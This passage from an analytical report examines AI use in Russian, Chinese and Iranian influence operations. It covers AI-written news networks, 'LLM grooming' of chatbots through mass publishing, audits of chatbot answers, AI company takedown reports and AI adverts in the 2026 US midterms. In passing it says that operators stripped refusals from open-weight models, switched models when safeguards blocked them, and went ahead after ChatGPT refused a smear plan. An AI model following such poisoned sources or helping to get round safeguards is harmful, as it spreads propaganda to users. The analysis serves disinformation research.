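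The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range. Subject matter also changed between June and October, according to a separate classifier that scored articles from 0 to 1. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell. The Hamas attack on Israel that October doesn't seem to explain the increases for guns and crime, which remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

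Wack and colleagues then tested persuasion on 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claim. The earlier, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. So AI let the operators publish more without an obvious loss of quality. The survey can't show how many people the site persuaded, because participants had agreed to read the articles and the study did not measure the site's real audience.

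This evidence comes from one site, and the researchers can't rule out that something else, such as its staff or budget, also changed when it adopted AI. But GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, so the same operators could probably expand further today.

Most of DC Weekly's articles were probably there to make the site look real. Its main purpose was apparently to spread just over a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. A 2.4-fold increase in articles therefore doesn't mean the operation had 2.4 times the effect.

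### From one site to hundreds

Several near-copies of DC Weekly appeared within months of the BBC's report. The cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2024) calls the wider network CopyCop, and other researchers call it Storm-1516. DC Weekly's reported owner was John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy who lives in Russia. He said he owned the new sites too, but denied they were part of a Russian influence operation.

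The network grew quickly. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, it was publishing over 19,000 articles a month in spring 2024. That was more than six times DC Weekly's monthly average in 2023. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reports that the network registered 120 websites in three days in May 2024. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes about 300 more to the network in less than nine months, including its first in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

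The sites far outnumber the people behind them. Recorded Future considers it very likely that Dougan operates the sites with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Treasury has also linked the three. The EU sanctioned Dougan and several others in 2025.

Files hacked from Dougan's devices have since provided more direct evidence. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that they confirm the think tank's funding. They also show that a man whom earlier press reports had placed in a GRU unit regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the websites in 2022 and 2023. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes Dougan as broke and complaining about how little he earned. If that is right, running hundreds of websites took very little paid labour.

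Dougan does not seem to run the whole operation, though. Recorded Future thinks the think tank probably made the deepfakes and other fabrications. The Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* describes leaked reports that mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread the stories, and that suggest coordination with Russia's Presidential Administration. Investigators can name only the people they find, so the real staff is surely larger. Still, the operation consists of a few organisations and perhaps dozens of people, and the main ones were involved before the network grew. AI made them more productive, but nothing in these cases suggests it brought in many new operators.

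The network is also less active than its number of websites suggests. Of 35 sites aimed at the US that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had carried the network's own stories or come up on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news, perhaps to build up a history before the operators needed them. In a June 2024 report, the company judged such AI-written articles less likely to affect the US election than the targeted stories, which reach people mainly through influencers. The leaked reports claim millions of views for the counterparties' posts, but the people who wrote the reports had an obvious reason to impress whoever was paying.

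The operators have also become less dependent on American AI companies. OpenAI could in principle have cut off DC Weekly's access to its model. By 2025, according to Recorded Future, the network was very likely running modified versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on its own servers. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers. Modifying a model to remove its refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and articles on the sites still contained stray notes from the AI. Newer open-weight models are much better, so this disadvantage has probably shrunk.

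### The Pravda network

The Pravda network publishes far more than CopyCop but writes almost none of its own material, mostly copying or translating from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Its roughly 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

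Hardly anyone seems to read these sites. The Decoder cites traffic data that put one of them below 1,000 visitors a day. Even if each of the 150 sites had 1,000 visitors a day, that would be only about 15 visitors for each new article.

Some researchers therefore think the articles are aimed at software. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. It could work if AI companies train models on the articles, or if a chatbot finds them when it searches the web to answer a question.

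The evidence of intent is stronger for the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor, than for Pravda. Internal papers obtained by Bloomberg describe the agency's plans to influence chatbots through imitations of Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. At least three of the imitations went online before their hosting company blocked them, according to InternetUA's summary (June 2026). The papers make it more plausible that Pravda was also meant to influence chatbots, but they don't show that its operators had the same plan or that the plan worked.

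### Why tests of chatbots disagree

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. It had tested the chatbots on 15 false stories and collected 450 answers. Riddle adds that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of cases and refused to answer in 18%, and that 56 answers linked to Pravda sites.

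Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates a month later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, including four that did both.

Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" According to the Al Jazeera opinion piece *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, NewsGuard wrote two thirds of its prompts to provoke a falsehood or present it as fact, and counted answers that merely urged caution as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

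The choice of prompts could produce the whole gap. Suppose chatbots repeat false claims in 5% of answers to neutral questions and 48% of answers to loaded ones. An audit in which two thirds of the prompts are loaded would report

(1/3 × 5%) + (2/3 × 48%) ≈ 34%

The 48% is invented, but it shows that both studies could be right about the same chatbots. NewsGuard's figure is more relevant to someone who wants a chatbot to write propaganda, and the 5% to someone who wants to check a rumour.

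Even among neutral questions, links to Pravda depended on the subject. In Alyukov and colleagues' data, all 34 links came from ten questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Three questions about well-known claims produced none. The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search finds mostly unreliable sources.

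The results also varied widely between chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot provided 28 of the 34 links. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but never linked to Pravda. Most of the false answers therefore had no visible connection to the network, although its articles could still have influenced them through a model's training.

Tests in 2026 used newer models but still produced conflicting results. In by far the largest, reported in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about Kremlin narratives matched those narratives, and the rate was lower for the other questions.

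The think tank Demos tested AI chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation with close links to Storm-1516. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported the claims, according to InternetUA's report of the study (July 2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not. Claude and the French model Mistral repeated the claims in about 70% of answers, but that figure includes answers that attributed a claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that it was unconfirmed. About 20% of Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's presented a claim as true.

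| Test | What the questions were about | Answers supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False Pravda stories, mostly with loaded prompts | about 33%, by a broad definition |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly obscure claims, with neutral prompts | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one Russian organisation | about 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | Contested or false claims in known data voids | 20% and 34% |
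| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin narratives | under 10% |

None of these rates measures how often people receive propaganda from chatbots, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how often users ask such questions. Greene and Shapiro's ordinary news questions are probably closest to normal use, and they gave the most reassuring results.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. An invented event starts out as a data void, because at first only the people who made it up have written about it. Alyukov and colleagues argue that an operator who wanted to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. That is a good reason to doubt that Pravda targets particular gaps, but a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill some by accident.

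Removing the sites may not help much either. When Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 of them from Claude's searches, the number of answers using those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The same claims may have been available elsewhere.

If data voids are the main weakness, most of Pravda's output is wasted. Another copy of a story that major newspapers have already debunked achieves little, but a single page can be effective if nobody else has covered the subject. The number of articles a network publishes is also a poor guide to how many people a story reaches. DC Weekly's yacht story would be in Category Five on the Breakout Scale because members of Congress repeated it, and few if any of Pravda's 3.6 million articles are likely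 to have reached that category.

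## State operators caught using ChatGPT

Researchers found the Russian websites by reading what they published. The company behind a chatbot can instead see what an operator asked for, in what language and at what hour, and sometimes what the operator's boss thought of the result. It can't see where the text went afterwards, so it has to search for it elsewhere.

### From a prompt to a post

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes typical warning signs. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English in the voice of ordinary Americans. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. Any of these habits can be innocent, so investigators need several together. Some users give clearer signs. According to OpenAI, the Russians who promoted the International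 Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that OpenAI rated in Category Three, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues to their nationality.

Tips from other companies also help OpenAI find these operators. Meta supplied the lead for "No Bell", a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The user was probably in Russia and wrote articles about African politics.

Investigators then search social media and news sites for the text that the account generated. Small edits don't hide it well. The No Bell user knew that readers take em dashes as a sign of AI writing, and one article appeared on a Ghanaian news site with the dashes removed and the sentences garbled. Once investigators have one post, they can look for others connected to it. Facebook shows where some Pages' managers are, and a Page that gave an editorial address in Argentina had managers in Uruguay, Armenia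 and Pakistan. Investigators can also spot connected accounts when they open in the same week or quote the same stranger within a few hours of each other.

An exact match is strong evidence of where a text came from, but weaker evidence of who controls the account that posted it. Identifying propagandists from their requests in the first place is less reliable still. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts "a meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be harmless or harmful depending on context, so a propagandist who asks only for translations looks much like any other user.

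### Thirty operations, fewer operators

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered five operations. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none scored above 2 on the six-step Breakout Scale. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported over 40 networks, but that total includes scams and hacking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the best current figure for influence operations alone, which is 30 in two and a half years. That averages one a month on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

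Some operators probably appear in the record more than once. OpenAI banned a Russian operation called Stop News in 2024 and again a year later (OpenAI, *Operation “Stop News”*, 2025). In 2026, it exposed a Chinese police campaign that led investigators to a website they had already linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network. Adding up different companies' cases would make the double counting worse. For example, OpenAI found that an operation exposed by Anthropic was the work of an actor OpenAI had already caught, under the name A2Z.

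Quite a few of the operators aren't states, at least not directly. One of the five in the first report was Stoic, an Israeli company that Meta also banned, according to KQED. Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company. In a campaign OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", Chinese users posed as Americans to complain about data centres. They probably worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients.

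"Trolling Stone", another case from February 2026, served no obvious government interest. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and attacked the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone for its coverage of him. OpenAI traced part of the work to a for-hire operator in Pakistan, whose instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also covers hacking and fraud, adds state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals to the kinds of actor caught. Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* reports that Iran was among the states that tried to spread propaganda with Claude. Together with the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic caught earlier, these cases fit the 2023 forecast by Goldstein and colleagues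 that firms selling propaganda would become more important.

### One prompt, seven tweets

Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale and had joined OpenAI by 2024, told reporters that year that AI helps with volume and translation but not with the main problem, distribution (reported by KQED). A Russian case from February 2026 is a small test of this claim.

OpenAI called the case "Fish Food" because the users were linked to Rybar ("fisherman"), a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI having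 written the text.

That is plausible, but all six tweets were AI-written, so there is no human-written tweet to compare them with. Follower counts also don't explain the whole gap in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet got over 2,600 times as many views. It got one view for every four followers, compared with one for every fifteen on the smaller account. The tweets were also worded differently, and resharing may have helped the popular one.

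AI saved the operator very little time here, since anyone can write seven tweets by hand in 15 minutes. An account with 600,000 followers is much harder to replace.

None of the six X accounts had a declared connection to Rybar, and OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets reached them. The accounts may belong to Rybar, or to clients and sympathisers who get their material from it. The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a price list of sorts for running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and supplying a network of amplifiers. Another document proposed an election interference team, apparently for Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year, of which the posts would have been a tiny part. OpenAI found no sign that any of it happened on the ground.

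### The plan that ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister that month. The user's proposed six-part plan included posting and amplifying negative comments through fake accounts, and using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and complain to Japanese politicians about her views on immigration. It also included accusing her of far-right leanings and stirring up anger about American tariffs.

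ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign it described followed the rejected plan closely, but without the part about Inner Mongolia. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the memes OpenAI found online did not seem to come from its models.

The campaign failed anyway. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of its social media accounts in the first few days. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The refusal may have made the campaign's Japanese worse. In November, the operators replaced its hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", with a more idiomatic version. But they had a plan, staff and other software, so losing one assistant hardly slowed them down.

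The status reports were more useful to investigators than the refused plan. The user called this work "cyber special operations" and described 300 operators in a single province, with similar teams elsewhere. They ran thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and over 300 foreign platforms, and experimented with open-weight Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm most of this. One unit reported over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. That figure is more believable than most because officials have little reason to invent a failure.

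The effort could still do harm despite low engagement, because much of it targeted individual dissidents. Operators falsely announced the death of Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. They boasted of filing thousands of complaints to get X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo, and when OpenAI checked, X had restricted it. According to the user, operators also posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about their public statements. Such a threat can work even if only its target sees it. OpenAI gave the effort no Breakout category, and it is hard to see which one would fit.

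### A research centre and seven journalists

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers two campaigns it called "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Neither relied mainly on fake social media accounts.

Dark Clark was a Russian operation in Latin America. It ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Through an invented manager named Mia Clark, the operation hired, paid and directed researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

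When OpenAI checked 36 of the Burke Institute's articles, 34 were copies of other people's work, some with the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) contacted one of the listed authors, who hadn't known that the site was using her name. The Social Research Center's operators instead paid people to write for it, even though ChatGPT could have written 60 articles in an afternoon. They presumably did this because a real researcher can interview experts and will vouch for the centre in good faith.

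Dark Clark's other work was cruder. In May 2026 the operators claimed to have written to schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school had done so, and a Polish news report about it prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

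During protests in Bolivia that month, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, its highest rating so far, because a politician had responded. One politician's response to one school event is a modest basis for that rating. Category Five also describes the operation, not what AI added to it, and an email to a school doesn't need AI. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but mostly to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

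AI probably helped the Iranian campaign more, although OpenAI rated that campaign lower. The users invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT polish long articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States, and pitched the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. Linvill thought that a few years ago, an operation like this would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would print.

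The total includes syndicated copies, so the number of separate articles is probably lower. One of the seven invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without prior review. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, carried at least 21 articles by four of the seven, or roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor but could not identify who was responsible.

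| Operation | Actor | Scale | Main role of ChatGPT | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Probably a private Chinese company with government clients | A set of fake X accounts | Writing comments, editing images | None given |
| Fish Food | Users linked to Rybar, at least some in Russia | Posts through many X and Telegram accounts | Writing and translating posts | Top of Three |
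| No Bell | One ChatGPT user, probably in Russia | 53 articles under one invented academic's name | Writing articles and posts | Low Four |
| Cyber special operations | Chinese law enforcement | Hundreds of staff, thousands of accounts | Editing status reports | None given |
| Bogus Bylines | Iranian users, possibly a contractor | Seven invented journalists, almost 100 articles | Polishing articles, writing pitches and comments | Four for articles, Two for comments |
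| Dark Clark | Russian users | A research centre with over 60 articles, plus hoaxes | Writing reports to superiors | Five |

### Do placed articles reach more people?

OpenAI concludes from its 30 cases that operations tend to reach further when they get material into real news outlets than when they rely on fake accounts. This sounds right, but the ratings can't prove it, because an operation gets a higher rating for placing an article whether or not anyone reads it.

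Trolling Stone, for example, reached the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina ran a few of its articles. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten engagements. Fish Food stayed in Category Three, although 150,000 people may have seen one of its tweets. Fish Food quite possibly had the larger audience.

Bogus Bylines allows a better comparison because the same operators tried both comments and articles. Their comments got few likes, views or replies. Their articles appeared in outlets with substantial audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. But follower counts don't measure how many people read an article, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions too.

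Placed articles do last longer. The accounts that attacked Takaichi began to disappear within days, while the Iranian campaign placed articles for over a year. The invented journalist's posts on Daily Kos were still up after OpenAI exposed them. Readers are also more likely to believe an article in a publication they know than a comment from a stranger.

But placing articles is slow. A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, or about one for each invented journalist. A single Trolling Stone account that followed its instructions would have posted a hundred comments in five days. So the method OpenAI considers most effective benefits least from unlimited AI-generated text, and a researcher who ranked accounts by how much they posted would never notice it.

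### What the companies don't see

OpenAI learned about the Chinese police operation because one official wanted help with reports. The operation's AI work seems to have run mostly on Chinese models that OpenAI can't observe. If that official had edited the reports with DeepSeek, OpenAI's record would be missing an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts. In The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Linvill made a similar point about the data centre campaign, doubting that China would use OpenAI if it were serious. Enforcement can also push operators to models that AI companies can't monitor. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some operators move to open-source models after its safeguards got in their way.

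The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, and warns that they aren't typical. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. OpenAI's reasons for picking a case can also be commercial. It devoted a whole report to two Chinese campaigns with almost no audience. One criticised the data centres that OpenAI depends on, and the other was connected to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. The evidence in that report looks sound, but OpenAI might not have published a report on a campaign of the same size that didn't affect its business.

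Much of the evidence about impact comes from people trying to impress their bosses. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI treats their claims with caution. The claim about the Lima hoax is more credible because newspapers covered the result. No similar coverage supports the staff figure for China's special operations.

A subtler problem is that heavy users are easier to catch, which makes misuse look concentrated even when it isn't. Suppose each request has a small chance d of giving the user away. Someone who makes n requests gets caught with probability

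P = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 30 operators made 3,000 political requests each, 10,000 unconnected people made ten each, and d were one in a thousand, the company would catch 95% of the operators, about 29 of them, but only 1% of the individuals, about 100. The individuals would have made 53% of all the requests, but only about 1% of the requests from users who were caught. The company probably wouldn't write case studies on those 100 people, so its published reports would show only the 29 organised operations.

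In practice, investigators follow links between accounts rather than judging requests one at a time, which probably biases detection even more towards large operations. The 30 operations in OpenAI's record are therefore good evidence that organised operators use ChatGPT, but very poor evidence that those operators account for most of its political misuse.

Careful operators cause the opposite error. A large state operation that runs its own models and writes its own reports would be missing from the data, and including it would make misuse look more concentrated.

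Evidence from outside the companies could show how much they miss. In July 2026 investigators found subscription invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's network, was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Dark Clark's operators often asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for some of its stunts, including a false story about diamond-brand collars for the Argentine president's dogs. But Lautman reports that neither OpenAI nor the investigators established that Dark Clark and Politology were the same. With enough finds like these invoices, researchers could check what fraction of the operators exposed by journalists also appear in the companies' reports.

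## Campaign adverts and Russian fakes in the 2026 US midterms

The operators whom AI companies caught mostly hid who they were, but in the 2026 US midterms, candidates and political groups used AI in adverts under their own names. AI tools were ordinary by then. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. The election is therefore a fair test of whether a few actors still dominate when nearly everyone in the business has the technology.

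### 220 adverts

The best count of AI adverts comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers follow news reports about AI adverts, search for adverts with an AI disclaimer, and look for deepfakes and other AI visuals in the adverts they already monitor. An advert counts even if AI produced only part of it. The spending figures are estimates by the tracking firm AdImpact. They cover showing the adverts on television, streaming services and websites, but not making them.

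The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures are from Greenwood and from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

| | May | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 33 | 164 | 220 |
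| Spending | $19.7 million | just under $80 million | $137 million |
| Republican share of adverts | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Republican share of spending | not given | 83% | 88% |
| Adverts with an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |

The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending for the 2024 elections. Some of the growth during 2026 comes from a more thorough search, since in May the coders had only just begun to review adverts themselves. But 20 of the first 33 adverts had appeared since the start of April, so use was clearly rising too. The change in method probably also explains part of the fall in disclosure, because the coders' own review added adverts without disclaimers, which a search for disclaimers would miss.

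The researchers call their total an undercount, and the adverts they missed are unlikely to be typical. Newspapers report a fabricated speech by an opponent, but an AI-generated handshake in the background of an advert is hard to spot, and only 30 states require any disclosure. The list therefore probably overrepresents deepfakes relative to cheap local adverts with minor AI-generated details, such as a sunset.

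Outsiders can't easily fill the gap from the platforms' public archives. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* describes how a New York University team searched Meta's and Google's political adverts by hand for a small "digitally created" label, because the platforms left it out of the data that researchers can export. The team ended up with 71 examples of AI use, many of them already famous.

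### 90% of what?

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter and attributed 90% of the adverts to Republican-affiliated groups. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) put spending by all political advertisers at more than $12 billion. The $187 million spent on known AI adverts was therefore at most 1.6% of all political advertising spending.

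If the $187 million extends Wesleyan's October list, the 90% is probably the Republican share of spending, not of adverts. About 42 of the 220 adverts on the October list did not come from Republicans. For those 42 to be only a tenth of the final list, it would have had to grow to 420 adverts in the last three weeks, and all the new adverts would have had to be Republican. The spending figures fit much better. Republicans had paid for 88% of the first $137 million, so they would reach 90% overall if they paid for 95% of the remaining $50 million. That is about their share of the spending added between September and October.

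Republicans' share of spending slightly overstates how much of the audience they reached. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more for each advert. Over two weeks in the autumn, Republicans spent 36% more than Democrats on Senate races but got only 20% more broadcast spots.

Whatever the exact figure, it measures the imbalance between parties, not concentration among actors. The Republican share would be 90% whether one national committee had paid for every Republican AI advert or 150 campaigns had paid for one or two each. A defender could deal with one committee in a single meeting, but would need a rule to cover 150 campaigns.

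### How many sponsors?

Wesleyan's May and September releases give the sponsors' party but not how many sponsors there were or what each one spent, so readers can't calculate the share of spending that came from the largest sponsors. The group has a list of adverts with an estimated cost for each, so it could presumably calculate that share in an afternoon.

The adverts ran in 34 states, but that doesn't show how many groups ran them, because one group can advertise in many places. In two weeks in May, Defend American Jobs alone spent money on adverts in 11 congressional races, though this counts all its adverts, not only those made with AI.

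A few sponsors stand out. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted at least 22 AI attack adverts from April to October. PolitiFact counted six that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted over several days about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas. The National Republican Senatorial Committee had made more than half a dozen by April, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). If all of these are on Wesleyan's list, these three sponsors account for about a sixth of its 220 adverts.

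That sixth could account for a much smaller share of the spending. Spending on the adverts on the list averaged about $620,000 each, and Blakeman may have paid little or nothing to post most of those videos. Some of them may not be on the list.

Spending on ordinary political adverts, the baseline for comparison, is also heavily concentrated among a few sponsors. In the same two weeks in May, sponsors spent just over $210 million on adverts in congressional and gubernatorial races. The 25 biggest paid for about half of that, and one of them, Tom Steyer, who was running for governor of California, paid for about a seventh. If 25 sponsors had paid for half the AI adverts, that would only match the normal pattern. Because the list has at most 220 sponsors, it could even mean that AI adverts were less concentrated than the rest.

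Outside groups make it harder to count the actors behind the adverts. They accounted for 77% of advertising spending in the four most expensive Senate races over two weeks in the autumn. Two groups with different names can have the same donor, and one consultant can make adverts for ten sponsors. A count of sponsors can therefore overstate the number of separate actors, as a count of TikTok accounts can, even though every advert has a name on it. Citizens for Sanity did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

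### Deepfakes, satire and synthetic handshakes

Much of the $137 million has little to do with misuse. Rogelberg reports that the adverts' use of AI ranges from replacing stock footage, such as a handshake, to recreating a candidate. A synthetic handshake does not deceive voters about anything they care about.

Nearly half of the adverts showed AI versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story. That is a little over 100 adverts, and if spending on them was average, sponsors spent somewhat less than $70 million on them. But even this group includes a lot of obvious satire. One of Blakeman's adverts shows New York's governor and the mayor of New York City selling a "political delusion pill" with side effects such as "chronic wallet shrinkage".

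Other adverts are much closer to forgery. In one, an AI version of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, laughs at cards with slogans such as "Death to America". The campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, made an advert in which an AI Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. In Oklahoma, a group spent more than $200,000 on television time for an undisclosed AI advert that put the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

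Kapoor and Narayanan's cost argument applies to some of these cases but not all. Any competent editor could have put the Oklahoma candidate next to Clinton twenty years ago, but a convincing video of Talarico giving a speech would have needed a very good double. Production was never the main expense here, however. Republicans told Axios that AI adverts are cheaper and easier to make, which is surely true, but an advert with $620,000 of airtime still costs almost as much as before. The saving is proportionally far larger for someone who posts videos for free, and cheaper production also lets a group try six versions in a week.

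Travis Ridout, one of Wesleyan's directors, worries that these adverts can work even on voters who recognise the AI, because they may still absorb the false claim. But some Republican operatives told Axios that most voters can now tell what is real, so deepfakes are risky for the campaigns that use them. Neither Ridout nor the operatives offer a measurement of the effect on votes. An experiment would have to compare the AI advert with a conventional attack advert that makes the same claim. If the two worked equally well, the harm would come from the false claim and the airtime, and AI would have added very little.

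### The campaigns of 12,977 candidates

Wesleyan's method finds conspicuous adverts. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber's *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* is much better evidence about routine use, because the researchers collected material whether or not anybody had noticed AI in it. They gathered what they could of the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to senator in US elections from 2023 to 2025. They included only the top two candidates in each general election race, which leaves out most candidates with little chance of winning.

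Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of about 105,000 images. Each candidate also received a combined score for text and images, from 0 (no AI) to 1 (entirely AI).

The image results are shaky. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from the study by Chen and colleagues, half of them labelled as AI-generated, and it agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time. The disagreements look worse when divided by type. The model missed about 56 of the 170 AI images, or a third, and flagged about 18 of the 170 others, or 10%. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine campaign images would have flagged more than 6.1% of the total, so its error rate on this material must be lower. But most of the flagged images could still be genuine. (Some of the labels it disagreed with may be wrong too, since they also came from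 a detector.)

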